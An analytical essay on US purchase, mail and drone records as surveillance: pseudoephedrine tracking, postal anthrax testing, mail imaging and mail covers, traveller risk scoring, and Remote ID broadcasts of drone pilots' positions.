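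*Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), the rule with which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put the Act into effect, limits how much each customer can buy. According to DEA training slides, shops may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day. A customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days, or 7.5 grams by mail order. Exceeding the 9-gram limit is a misdemeanour for the customer.

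These limits are high enough for one patient. Someone who takes the maximum adult dose of 240 milligrams every day uses 7.2 grams in 30 days, but the law counts a little under 6 grams of that because it excludes the salt in each tablet's stated weight. A parent buying for two such patients needs almost 12 grams by the legal count and breaks the law by buying that much.

Something like this seems to have happened to Tim Naveau in September 2006. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, police arrested him for buying Claritin-D, an allergy medicine that contains pseudoephedrine. He took a tablet a day and had stocked up because his son, who had the same allergy, was leaving for a church camp. An encyclopedia entry is thin evidence. Naveau had presumably bought more than the legal limit, so he may have been guilty of the offence as written. But the limit is meant to identify people who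 supply methamphetamine laboratories, and nothing in the account suggests that he had anything to do with the drug.

Paper logbooks don't enforce a monthly limit very well because each shop sees only its own sales. Many states therefore adopted electronic tracking, usually through the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). The cashier enters the customer's identification, and the system adds up that person's recent purchases at every participating shop. If the new purchase would exceed the limit, the cashier receives an instruction to refuse the sale. A private company, Appriss, developed and manages the software, and the manufacturers of pseudoephedrine products pay for it.

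NPLEx works somewhat like a yes-or-no sensor at the till, since the cashier learns only whether the sale may go ahead. But it has to keep a record of everyone's purchases to give that answer, whereas a bomb dog can check a bag without a record of earlier ones.

### Fewer laboratories, as much methamphetamine

The best evidence on the sales restrictions comes from Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*. Thirty-five states passed their own laws at different times between 2004 and 2006, before the federal Act applied nationwide. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states that did not yet have one. If the number of laboratories fell by half in the first group and by a fifth in the second, they would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to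 the law. Their model also allowed each state its own underlying trend, to avoid attributing a decline already under way to the law.

They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories declined most, so total domestic production fell by less, about 25%. The drop in laboratories was valuable in itself because home laboratories catch fire, explode and leave toxic waste where people live, sometimes with children in the house.

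The supply of methamphetamine hardly seems to have changed. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in its purity-adjusted price, no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in related arrests. Users could apparently get the drug from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were increasing around then. These measures are indirect, and the workplace tests ended in April 2006, but the results are consistent with one another.

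None of this shows that recording buyers closed the laboratories. The state laws imposed purchase limits, storage behind the counter, identification and logbooks, often all at once, and the study dates each law from whichever restriction came first. Only 24 of the 35 states required a logbook. The purchase limits and behind-the-counter storage may have caused most of the decline. But the study counts laboratories that police discovered, and logbooks help police discover them, so the true decline may have been larger than 36%.

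The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013) reports that laboratory incidents, which include dump sites and seized equipment, peaked at over 24,000 in 2004, fell until 2007 and then began to rise. It attributes the rise mainly to a new method of making small batches and to "smurfing", in which members of a group each buy the legal amount at several shops and pool their purchases. NPLEx adds up purchases by person, not by group, so ten people can together buy 90 grams in 30 days without being refused.

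GAO concluded that electronic tracking helps to enforce the limits and gives investigators leads, but had not reduced laboratory incidents. The finding on incidents is weaker evidence than the 36%, because it is based on a rising trend in the three states that had used tracking longest (Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee), which can't show how many laboratories there would have been without tracking. Smurfing does explain how a system could count every purchase correctly and still fail to reduce the number of laboratories.

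Oregon and Mississippi made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription, and laboratory incidents fell in both states. According to Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, Mississippi's seizures of small laboratories rose with the national trend until its law of February 2010, then dropped sharply over the rest of the year. Smurfers have more trouble collecting prescriptions than packets from a shop because each of them has to persuade a doctor. Prescription sales are exempt from the logbook, but patients' purchases still appear in medical files, and GAO obtained figures on them from Mississippi's prescription drug monitoring database.

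An earlier intervention had a much bigger effect without recording any shoppers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 government effort that disrupted the supply of precursors higher up the chain. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and use among arrestees fell by 55%, though property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The market recovered within about 18 months. Even so, no study of retail records has found a comparable effect, probably because a few wholesalers matter more and are easier to watch than every pharmacy customer in the country.

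### Who ends up in the records

The American design records far more innocent people, because it logs everyone who buys more than a single dose, and nearly all of them have a cold or an allergy. The European design leaves most private buyers unrecorded, but anyone a seller reports is under suspicion from the start and may never find out. For somebody with an unusual hobby or a foreign accent, that may be worse than being one of millions of names in a pharmacy database, under a limit in grams that applies equally to every customer.

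Police can search the American records more freely. The Act lets federal, state and local law enforcement see the logbooks, but only to enforce drug-control law or recall a product. That restriction is a real barrier to other uses, though drug-control law is a broad category. A European report goes to the national contact point, and police elsewhere have no general archive of private customers to search. If a bomber bought an openly sold chemical last winter, the Regulation gives police no record of the purchase unless the seller reported it as suspicious at the time.

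The value of purchase records depends on the crime. A methamphetamine cook needs new supplies every few weeks, so past purchases help to predict future ones, and police may find the laboratory while it is still running, whereas a bomber may buy only once. Attacks are so rare that a European register of every buyer would consist almost entirely of people no investigator would ever need to look up. In Norway, the problem was that PST could not deal with the 41 names it already had. Reporting by sellers therefore seems better for explosives, as long as someone is assigned to read the reports.

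Most of the American archive isn't needed to enforce the purchase limits, which weakens the case for keeping it. NPLEx can decide whether to block a sale using only the customer's purchases from the past 30 days. The remaining 23 months of records that the Act requires sellers to keep are useful only to inspectors and investigators. A system that deleted each entry after 30 days would block exactly the same purchases, so success at blocking sales doesn't justify keeping records longer. Police would lose leads on smurfers, who are easier to spot in longer records, for instance when the same ten people reach their limits month after month. That is a reason to keep some records longer, but it should be weighed against the privacy of everyone else in the database.

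The manufacturers' role also deserves some suspicion. They pay for NPLEx, and GAO found that requiring a prescription appears to reduce demand for their products. Tracking lets shops keep selling those products without a prescription, which gives the companies a reason to prefer recording every customer to losing some of them, though it doesn't make the system useless.

### A code for gun shops

Payment cards produce an even cruder record. Card networks give each shop a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its type of business. In September 2022 the International Organization for Standardization approved a separate code for gun and ammunition shops, which had previously been classed under sporting goods or other general categories. Supporters pointed out that several mass shooters had bought weapons on credit cards shortly before their attacks. They argued that the code would let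 banks notice and report a sudden run of such purchases, as they already report signs of money laundering. Opponents feared that it would create a register of gun owners. In March 2023 the large card networks paused their plans to introduce the code. California then passed a law requiring it, while states including Florida and Texas passed laws against its use.

The code shows the type of shop and the payment shows the amount, but neither shows what the customer bought. The register entry for Breivik's 121-kroner payment likewise identified a chemical seller but not what he bought. A $900 payment under the gun-shop code could be for a rifle, a gun safe or lessons. A rifle bought at a general sporting goods store would not appear under that code. To tell a worrying purchase from an ordinary one, the bank would have to look at the customer's other spending.

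## Mail and cargo records: from dangerous parcels to senders and travellers

An address label, much like a card payment, names the people at either end but usually doesn't show what passed between them. In autumn 2001, somebody took advantage of this by posting anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. According to GAO's *Anthrax Detection*, 22 people caught the disease and five died. Two of the dead worked at a Washington sorting centre that the sealed letters had passed through.

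The US Postal Service then adopted two systems. The Biohazard Detection System tests the air around sorting machines for anthrax. Mail Isolation, Control and Tracking is meant to find the letter that the anthrax came from, using the marks that the machines put on each envelope and the photographs they take of it. The photographs have also helped police look for people.

### Testing the air over the sorting machines

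Letters from street mailboxes first go through a machine that postmarks them. Its rollers pinch each envelope, which can force spores out through the paper, so a hood over that point draws in air. USPS's *Biohazard Detection System (BDS) Briefing Sheet*, from about 2003, says the equipment then spends an hour collecting particles from the air in sterile water. It injects the water into a cartridge and runs a polymerase chain reaction, which copies the DNA in the sample many times and compares it with a template of anthrax DNA. The test takes about half an hour, while the equipment collects the next sample, so staff get their first result after 90 minutes and another every hour.

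If the DNA matches, an alarm sounds, everyone leaves the building, and the Postal Service alerts emergency services and the Department of Homeland Security. An outside laboratory tries to grow anthrax from the sample, and the mail stays inside until it is safe to deliver. The controlling computer logs how the equipment is running, according to USPS's *BDS Technology*. Neither document describes the system recording anything about the letters.

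The air test can show only whether there was anthrax DNA over a particular machine in a particular hour. In a 2003 trial at 15 sorting centres, the Postal Service ran over 2,000 tests on more than 25 million items, or roughly 12,500 items per test. An alarm would therefore narrow the source to thousands of letters without identifying a sender, much as a positive sewage sample narrows it only to a whole district.

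The trial's 2,000 tests produced no false alarms, but a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.15% per test would still have about a 5% chance of that result. At that rate, the 742 units in the Postal Service's first order would cause about 11 needless evacuations every day if each ran ten tests a day. Postal managers told auditors in 2013 that the system had never produced a positive alert, so the real rate must be far lower. But as far as anyone knows, there was no anthrax to find, so this record can't show how reliably the system would detect a real attack.

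The air test also misses any substance it isn't designed to detect. On 16 April 2013, staff at the US Senate's mail screening facility found an envelope addressed to Senator Roger Wicker that contained ricin, a poison from castor beans. The test had raised no alarm because it checks for anthrax DNA.

### Finding the letter

After the ricin letters, the Postal Service's Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG), its internal watchdog, reviewed the tracing system. Its report, *Mail Isolation, Control, and Tracking* (2013), describes a set of procedures from 2004 for use after an air-test alarm. Staff stop the machines, hold the trucks and recall any that have left. They then pick out the letters postmarked within a set number of minutes of the alarm, and use the identification tag that the postmarking machine prints on every envelope to find the one that set off the alarm.

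The same machine photographs each envelope. Software reads the address from the picture and turns it into a barcode, which other machines use to sort the letter. This is the photographs' main purpose, and the Postal Service would need them even if nobody had ever posted anthrax. However, an FBI agent's affidavit in a ricin case, quoted in the Associated Press's *AP Interview*, described them as part of the tracking programme, as did much of the press coverage.

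Patrick Donahoe, then the postmaster general, said in the same interview that the tracking programme was meant to show which building and machines a dangerous letter had passed through. The Postal Service generally kept the images for between 7 and 30 days to check deliveries, forward mail and confirm postage. Donahoe said there was no database of them. USPS OIG's *Access Controls Over Mail Imaging Systems* gives a wider range of retention periods, from 4 seconds to 120 days, across more than 6,600 machines.

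According to the inspector general, nobody could search the machines' images by name or address. An investigator could look up what went through a certain machine at a certain time, but not what a certain person had received that month.

Wicker's envelope had no return address. Postal inspectors analysed the machines' images and worked with the FBI on the ricin investigations, in which the air test and the 2004 procedures played no part. Letters from one mailbox tend to stay together on their way through a sorting centre, so the envelopes on either side of an anonymous letter can suggest where the sender posted it. The return addresses of people who merely used the same mailbox therefore become clues. Donahoe said that law enforcement had used the images "a couple of times" (WKAR, 2013). Tracing a poisoned letter is close to what the tracking programme was for, so this was hardly repurposing.

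The Privacy Act gives people rights over federal records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. The inspector general concluded that the Act did not cover the images, because the machines could not be searched that way. The lack of a name search made the photographs less useful for watching individuals, but it also meant that people had no rights over the photographs under the Act.

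It may not be much of a technical barrier. The machines have to read the address to sort each letter, and since 2017 the Postal Service has offered Informed Delivery, a free service that emails customers pictures of the letters due to reach them that day. The service has to match images to delivery addresses, so whether the images can be searched by address depends mostly on what the Postal Service permits.

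### Copying down the outside of somebody's mail

Police could watch a person's mail long before there were cameras in sorting centres. The practice, called a mail cover, has had official rules since 1879. Postal staff record what is on the outside of a target's letters and parcels, such as the sender's name and address, and pass it to investigators without telling the target. Opening anything sealed requires a search warrant.

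An agency can request a mail cover without involving a judge. It applies in writing to the Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's police force, and explains which law the target is breaking and how the mail cover would help. Barksdale (2023), the chief postal inspector, listed the permitted grounds in a letter to senators: protecting national security, finding a fugitive, getting evidence of a crime or a postal offence, and identifying property that the government could confiscate.

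The Inspection Service processed about 49,000 mail covers in the 2013 financial year, according to USPS OIG's *Postal Inspection Service Mail Covers Program* (2014). Its own inspectors requested 41,760 of them, other police forces and agencies requested 6,391, and about 1,000 concerned national security. A computer generated and approved about 34,000 of the requests, so the total overstates how many people were being watched. USPS OIG's *U.S. Postal Inspection Service Mail Covers Program* (2015) explains that these automatic covers generally last a day and concern drugs in the mail. When inspectors enter a seized item in their database, the software opens and closes a mail cover for it. Excluding these leaves about 15,000 conventional requests.

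The auditors sampled 196 requests from outside agencies. Someone without written authority had approved 41 of them, or 21%. In another 13%, the justification was inadequate or staff had copied it wrongly into the computer, so the share of unjustified requests must be somewhat lower than 13%. The computer also listed 928 covers as active after they had ended.

Outside agencies are supposed to return the forms listing the target's correspondents within 60 days, but 61% of the forms in the sample had not come back on time. When the auditors followed up on 75 of those files in 2015, 49 were still missing the forms, in at least one case more than two years after the mail cover had ended. Postal inspectors had also closed 79 of 120 of their own files without the forms. By then, according to the auditors, the Inspection Service had fixed the problems with approvals, but many of the lists of names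 and addresses were still unaccounted for.

Eight senators from both parties asked for newer figures in 2023. Harwell reported the answer in the Washington Post in 2024, in *Law enforcement is spying on thousands of Americans’ mail, records show*. Since 2015 the Inspection Service had received more than 60,000 requests, about 6,700 a year, and had approved 97% of them. Between 2015 and 2023 its inspectors had also recorded the outsides of 312,000 other items, about 35,000 a year. These recordings look like the successors to the automatic covers of 2013. If so, ordinary requests fell by more than half after the audits, though the two sets of figures may not cover quite the same things.

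Senator Ron Wyden called the approvals a rubber stamp. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because investigators may not submit weak requests. But the 2014 audit found fault with the recorded justification in 13% of its sample, and the Inspection Service later refused only 3% of requests. Unless the requests had improved a lot, the Service was probably approving some weak ones.

### Open to view

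The government defends mail covers on the ground that the outside of an envelope is open to view. The sender writes the address for postal workers to read, and American courts have consistently held that nobody can reasonably expect it to stay private. The inspector general defended the sorting machines' photographs on the same ground.

The eight members of the U.S. Senate (2023) replied that a list of someone's correspondents can reveal that person's politics, religion and causes. They pointed out that the government needs a court order to monitor the equivalent data for email, and that no law requires the Inspection Service to run mail covers for other agencies or to keep them secret from the targets afterwards. They wanted a federal judge to approve each mail cover, except in emergencies.

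The argument from *Jones*, that a month of public trips can be private because no stranger sees them all, is harder to apply to mail, because a regular carrier may well see every letter that reaches a house. But the carrier doesn't normally write down the senders or pass the list to the tax authorities. A mail cover takes away the privacy people have because a carrier with several hundred other houses to visit ordinarily pays little attention to who writes to them.

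The senators also asked whether *Carpenter* had changed the law on mail covers. Barksdale answered that it was a narrow decision about phone location, and that knowing where a letter came from is very different from knowing where a person has been every minute for years. He had a point, since a mail cover doesn't record the recipient's movements. *Chatrie* has since made *Carpenter* look less narrow, but the majority in *Chatrie* was still concerned with a person's movements. A challenge to mail covers would succeed only if the Supreme Court gave similar protection to a list of contacts, and its 1970s decisions on dialled phone numbers point the other way.

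The senators' position had historical support. In 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had photographed the outsides of more than two million items of mail and opened hundreds of thousands of letters. Barksdale objected that opening letters "under the guise of a mail cover" was not a mail cover, and that the agencies had hidden it from the Post Office. His objection is correct for the opened letters, but the episode also shows how hard it was for the Post Office to control what other agencies did once they had access to the mail.

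### Address checks for immigration agents

In April 2025 the Inspection Service joined a Homeland Security task force for finding and deporting immigrants, according to the Daily Herald's *USPS law enforcement assists Trump ‘mass deportation’ effort, sources and records show*, a reprinted Washington Post story. Immigration officials wanted mail covers, package-tracking data, and customers' online account details, card data and IP addresses. An internal email about a meeting with those officials read, "We want to play well in the sandbox." The Post's sources said the Inspection Service's leaders agreed to take part because they feared the White House might seize control of the Postal Service.

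The digital-rights group EFF called both requests, for mail covers and for the other data, alarming. In June, Lynch (2025) and other members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Postal Service to demand details of any agreement.

In August 2026, USPS OIG's *Assessment of Postal Inspection Service's Participation in Immigration Operations* (2026) reported that nine postal inspectors had moved to Homeland Security task forces and 39 had helped other agencies with investigations with an immigration-related component. Government Executive's *Postal inspectors aren't being pulled away from mail crime investigations* (2026) quotes the auditors as saying the 39 mainly ran address checks for the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and helped where targets used the mail to traffic drugs or launder money. The auditors found no resources diverted "solely" to immigration enforcement.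 Barksdale wrote that no postal inspector acts as an immigration officer.

Both statements can be true and still leave the main privacy question open. Lawmakers had asked the auditors whether immigration work was taking staff away from white-collar crime, so the auditors counted staff. Bureaucracy Times' *The Postal Watchdog Counted Heads. The Tax Watchdog Counted Hours* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that the auditors did not say how many address checks the inspectors ran. If 39 inspectors each ran ten checks a day, they would complete 78,000 in 200 working days, but they could equally have run a few dozen in total.

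It is not publicly known whether ICE also got the mail covers and tracking data it reportedly wanted. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, was already among the main users of mail covers a decade earlier, so the request was less new than some of the coverage implied. The use that the auditors confirmed, address checks, probably didn't require the sorting machines' photographs, because a postal service already has to know who gets mail where.

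### Scoring containers, then passengers

American customs officers can open only a small share of the containers that reach the country's ports. In the 1990s the customs service built the Automated Targeting System to help them choose. The software applies weighted rules to each shipment's electronic paperwork and adds up a score. To use invented numbers, a first-time shipper might add 40 points, a roundabout route 30, and goods worth less than the cost of shipping them 50. A container with all three would score 120, and if the threshold for inspection were 100, an officer would look inside. Another part of the system reviews export paperwork, which matters for tracking AI chips.

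Scoring shipments was artifact monitoring, but the scores had always been partly about people. The paperwork names the sender and the recipient, and a rule about first-time shippers assesses the shipper as well as the parcel.

On 2 November 2006 the Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over customs, disclosed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the system also produced risk assessments of people who crossed the US border, including American citizens. Customs had been assessing travellers this way for several years. The department said it was not collecting anything new and only wanted to describe an existing practice more openly.

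For travellers, the system drew on border-crossing records, watch lists, police databases and airline reservations. A reservation typically includes the passenger's name, contact details, travel companions, itinerary, seat, baggage and method of payment. It can also include remarks from the airline or travel agent, such as a request for a wheelchair or a religious meal. The department planned to keep the data for up to 40 years, reasoning that a terrorist or criminal might remain active for that long.

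Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that the government was secretly rating millions of people who were not suspected of anything. Travellers could not see their assessments or directly challenge them, but the notice allowed the department to share data from the system quite widely, including with agencies deciding whether to hire someone or grant a licence. Critics also expected a great many false alarms because very few travellers are terrorists.

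Some of them thought the programme was illegal. Congress had banned the department from spending money to develop or test algorithms that assign risk to passengers who are not on a watch list. The department answered that the ban applied only to Secure Flight, a separate programme for checking airline passengers. The ban was in the law's section on Secure Flight, but its wording was general, so neither reading was unreasonable.

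The department's main reply was that border officers have always decided whom to question, and that the system helped them to decide better. It often cited Raed al-Banna, a Jordanian whom the system singled out for questioning at Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2003. Officers were not satisfied with his answers and refused him entry. In 2005 he blew up a car in the Iraqi city of Hilla, killing more than 100 people, and investigators identified him from fingerprints that officers had taken in Chicago. This single case is striking, but nobody knows what he would have done in the United States, and it does not show how many harmless people the system picked out. The evidence on cargo had similar gaps. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office was still urging customs to test regularly how well the system chose shipments.

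In August 2007 the department published a revised notice that cut the retention period from 40 years to 15 and pointed travellers to a complaints procedure. It also allowed them to see the reservation data that airlines had supplied, though still not the assessments. The department said that travellers, unlike cargo, did not receive a numerical score. The system compared their data with watch lists and with patterns from past investigations. The distinction makes little difference to a traveller pulled aside because their booking fits a pattern.

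Travellers who asked for their files that year found more than flight details. According to the Washington Post, an officer had noted that John Gilmore, a civil liberties campaigner, was carrying a book called *Drugs and Your Rights*. The department denied any interest in what people read. But such entries can appear without anyone planning them, because officers can record whatever they find curious in a file that has room for remarks.

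### Why nobody turned the air test on people

A natural explanation for these different histories is that a stored, searchable record with names on it invites new uses. The four practices give it a rough test:

| Practice | Names people? | Keeps a record? | Can staff search it by person? | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air test | No | Only of how the equipment is running, apart from positive samples | No | None known |
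| Photographs of mail | Yes | Usually for days or weeks | Not in 2013 | Tracing the senders of poisoned letters |
| Mail covers | Yes | Only after a request | Each request names a person or address | Drug, tax, national security and other cases |
| Automated Targeting System | Yes | 15 years for travellers | Yes | Assessing travellers |

The air test and the targeting system fit the pattern well. The photographs fit too, since they had names and some storage but no search by name, and Donahoe knew of only a couple of police uses. Mail covers are harder to fit. In 1879 there was no archive to search, but postal workers had to read the names on envelopes and a rule let investigators ask for a copy, which was enough to monitor people. Storage then lets investigators look back to a time before they suspected anybody, and search makes each new question easy to answer.

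The air test protects people because it mixes their letters together, not because it can detect only anthrax. According to the Postal Service's briefing sheet, the test can be adapted to other biological threats. In principle, a cartridge for cannabis DNA would turn it into a drug detector. But each test would still give one result for about 12,500 letters, and past results could not be used to learn about any one person. To trace an alarm to a sender, police would need the tags and photographs from the tracing system that runs alongside the test, so the protection lasts only as long as there are limits on that system.

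Customs could easily extend the targeting system from cargo to travellers because cargo manifests and airline reservations are similar records. Both list names, routes, dates and payments, so customs needed new data and rules but not a new kind of system. The Norwegian customs adviser whose enquiry about chemicals produced a list with Breivik's name on it made a similar move from goods to people by hand.

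Records are also put to a new use only if someone asks for it and someone agrees. The Inspection Service could have refused to run mail covers for other agencies, and in 2025 it apparently agreed to help with immigration partly for political reasons. Customs assessed travellers despite Congress's spending ban. Rules about who may use a record depend on the people who interpret them, but no change of policy can produce names that the air test never collected.

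Four practices in one country can't prove much, especially as three of them are well known because they affected people. There must be plenty of government files full of names that nobody has repurposed, and the news doesn't report on those. The explanation is better as a warning about what can happen to such records than as a prediction.

The Postal Service could reduce the risk by deleting its photographs sooner, but investigators might then lose ones they need. Wicker's letter was postmarked 8 April 2013 and turned up on 16 April, so a photograph kept for only seven days would already have been deleted. Letters with unknown substances still arrive. CBS News' *Feds investigating suspicious letters sent to election officials and congressional offices* described a batch that federal investigators were looking into in October 2026. The Postal Service might do better to encrypt the photographs,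 keep them for a few weeks, and release them only by machine and time. Investigators could then look at the envelopes around a poisoned letter, but could not easily call up everything that one person had received. They could still ask for a mail cover, because any postal worker can read an envelope.

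## Drones that broadcast the position of their pilots

US rules require most drones to broadcast their pilot's rough position at least once a second during a flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, calls this system Remote ID and compares it to a digital licence plate. The comparison leaves out the pilot's position, since a licence plate identifies only the vehicle.

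The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gives pilots three ways to comply. They can fly a "standard" drone, which has a built-in transmitter, attach a broadcasting module to an older drone, or fly without broadcasting in an area the FAA has recognised for the purpose, such as a model-aircraft club's field. Pilots had until September 2023 to comply, though in practice the deadline slipped to March 2024.

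A standard drone broadcasts eight items:

| Item | What it describes | Required accuracy, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number or temporary session ID | Drone | Not applicable |
| Latitude and longitude of the control station | Pilot | 30 metres |
| Altitude of the control station | Pilot | 5 metres |
| Latitude and longitude of the drone | Drone | 30 metres |
| Altitude of the drone | Drone | 46 metres |
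| Speed and direction | Drone | Set by the technical standard the maker uses |
| Time of the position reading | Both | Not applicable |
| Emergency status, such as a lost control link | Drone | Not applicable |

The control station is whatever the pilot steers with, usually a handset or a phone. The FAA requires the station's broadcast position to correspond to the pilot's, so if someone steers with a wristband, the drone can report the wristband's position. The drone also broadcasts the control station's altitude to help officers find a pilot standing on a roof. This altitude has to be about ten times as accurate as the one broadcast for the drone itself.

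### From a serial number to a name

Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver, often just a smartphone with the right app, can read the broadcast. The range may be about a mile, so they don't have to be able to see the drone.

The broadcast contains no name. Finding the owner's name means matching the drone's serial number to the FAA's register, which holds owners' names and contact details. Only the FAA can do this directly, and it may share the result with government agencies for security or law enforcement. For people who register small drones under the usual procedure, the public can see only the owner's country, state, city, postcode and number of drones. The FAA won't normally name the owner to a member of the public who supplies a serial number. It may do so for someone who supplies the registration number, which isn't broadcast but is marked on the outside of the drone, where a person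 who finds it after a crash could read it.

The FAA calls the broadcast anonymous because it doesn't include the pilot's name. But an angry neighbour can still use the broadcast position to find the pilot. A pilot who flies from their back garden also reveals roughly where they live. In a dense street, an error of 30 metres could cover several houses, but a person looking over the fences could soon find the right one.

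### Why police want to find the pilot

Police rarely find a drone's pilot unless the drone broadcasts the pilot's position. Defense Daily reported that Los Angeles International Airport had documented 205 reports of nearby drones since April 2016 and had identified and contacted the operator once. In December 2018, drone sightings near the runway at London's Gatwick Airport led to the cancellation of hundreds of flights and affected about 140,000 passengers.

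The FAA expects that many of the pilots police find will be careless or unaware of the rules rather than malicious. An officer who knows where the pilot is can walk over and ask them to land. A name from the register is slower to act on, and the registered owner may not be the person flying. Location checks on chips in data centres can track the chips without tracking people, but an officer dealing with a drone over a runway has to reach whoever is holding the controller.

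Many commenters on the draft rule objected that criminals would simply not broadcast. The FAA answered that a silent drone would then stand out. That is true only if police can detect the drone some other way and nearly everyone else complies. Suppose 1,000 drones fly over a city, one of them is hostile and silent, and 5% of the others are silent because their owners forgot or never heard of the rule. Police would then have about 51 silent drones to investigate, instead of all 1,000. If 20% of the others were silent, police would have about 200 to investigate.

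The real rate is unclear. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review of Remote ID, gives no figure. The FAA warns police that a missing record doesn't prove a flight is unlawful.

A hostile pilot could also transmit false information. The rules don't require any way to authenticate messages, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes one. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) deals mainly with collisions that false positions might cause, but a false pilot position could also send officers to an innocent person.

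### Who else might find the pilot

The draft rule drew about 53,000 comments, and the pilot's position was among the most disputed items. Pilots described confrontations, assaults and threats, some involving firearms, and cited news reports of people shooting at drones. Others feared that the signal would lead to burglaries or help criminals track women and young pilots. Some mentioned the 1989 murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, which led Congress to restrict access to drivers' records.

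The FAA acknowledged the safety concern but called the added risk marginal. It replied that assault and interfering with an aircraft are both illegal, and that worried pilots could fly from somewhere with restricted access. The FAA said separately that the location of a control station is no more private than that of a crewed aircraft. That comparison is weak on safety, because a stranger can walk up to a drone pilot on the ground but can't reach the pilot of an airliner in flight.

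It is still unclear how much danger the broadcast adds. The incidents in the comments happened before the rule required anyone to broadcast, so they are evidence that some people are hostile to drone pilots, but not that Remote ID makes attacks more common. An angry neighbour can often find a pilot by looking around, so the signal probably matters most when the pilot is out of sight.

The danger is much greater in a war. Before the American rule existed, the Chinese manufacturer DJI put an identifying signal, distinct from Remote ID, in its drones. The title of *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) indicates that others could read it. Press reports from the war in Ukraine described forces using drone-detection equipment to locate operators, who could then come under fire. Hobbyists don't face that threat, but the same kind of equipment that helps an airport find a careless pilot can help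 an army find an enemy one, and pilots can't control who receives the signal.

### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the rule. He argued that it let the government track "everyone, everywhere, all the time" without a warrant. He also said it intruded on the home, because people fly drones low in private gardens where fences and trees hide them.

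The court rejected the claim in July 2022. Judge Pillard's opinion in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022) starts from the fact that people nearly always fly drones where others can see them. Brennan had challenged the rule on its face, meaning as a whole and before anyone had used it against him, so pointing to some possible abuses was not enough, and he had to show that the rule would be unlawful in every application.

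Pillard gave three further reasons. The first was that the rule makes people install a transmitter but doesn't make the police listen to it, and under *Karo* installing a tracker is not in itself a search.

Drones broadcast their pilots' positions only locally, and flights are short. An FAA survey found that recreational pilots make about seven flights a month, totalling 94 minutes. The FAA's draft rule would have made drones report over the internet to private companies, which would have stored the data. The final rule dropped this requirement, and the FAA said it had no plans to log flights itself.

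The rule also limits who can connect a drone's broadcast to its owner's name. Pillard understood that police could get owners' details only through the FAA unless regulators took further action.

The point about short flights seems right for a typical hobbyist. A drone that broadcasts once a second sends over 5,600 position readings in 94 minutes of flying, about as many as Timothy Carpenter's phone carrier recorded in eight weeks. But those 94 minutes are only 0.2% of the month, so the readings reveal where somebody flies and very little about the rest of their life. A professional who flies eight hours a day on 20 working days would broadcast for about a hundred times as long, and would have a better case.

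Pillard was less convincing in suggesting that the coordinates reveal nothing about the pilot's relationship to a place, such as whether he is at home. Anyone can look up coordinates on a map. The argument that the tracking is too brief to be a search is also weaker since *Chatrie*, in which obtaining two hours of phone location data counted as one, although those records, unlike the drone's signal, were not public.

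The court left pilots free to argue that the rule is unconstitutional as applied to their own flights, for example if police used it to follow them continuously or to watch their home. Someone facing an enforcement action can also object on the facts of that case. The court didn't decide whether an existing exception to the warrant requirement, such as the one for closely regulated businesses, would apply if reading the signal were a search.

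### Faster access for police

When the court ruled, few local police could make much use of Remote ID. GAO found in 2024 that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about it. That December, during a wave of reported drone sightings in New Jersey, police in East Brunswick told Fox News they knew of no FAA database they could use. An officer with a receiver could see a serial number and a position, but had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name.

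In June 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the FAA 60 days to arrange automated, real-time access to the personal information behind Remote ID signals for federal, state and local agencies enforcing "applicable Federal or State law". The order requires privacy safeguards and compliance with the Privacy Act, but its purpose is much wider than aviation safety.

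The FAA's DiSCVR system was working by January 2026. In March, DroneDJ (2026) reported that officers could now identify a drone's operator in minutes. The officer enters the drone's serial number, and the system returns any matching registration and flight permissions. According to the FAA, DiSCVR doesn't receive Remote ID signals or track drones, and its main benefit is that police can quickly rule out harmless pilots.

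Police access is still patchy. It runs through the Department of Homeland Security, and most forces have to ask an intermediary to search on their behalf. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* reported that the system was active at 25 of 78 fusion centres, the regional offices where federal and local agencies share intelligence. GAO notes that the Justice Department chose not to take part, and still lists Homeland Security's planned app for officers as unfinished.

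These changes weaken the court's third reason. The FAA had told the judges that it would need to amend its public notice under the Privacy Act before police could match names to signals for purposes beyond aviation safety and security. A new challenge might therefore begin with what that notice allows and how police have used the names.

The assumption that nobody stores the flights has weakened too, because private companies can store them even though the FAA said it would not. AeroDefense, which sells drone detection to sites such as campuses and public venues, announced in State Aviation Journal that its customers can share live and historical positions of drones and their pilots with local police, Homeland Security and the FBI at no extra charge. The FAA acknowledged in 2021 that members of the public might build systems like this. It pointed out that the systems wouldn't contain names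 from its register, but police with access to DiSCVR can now add those names.

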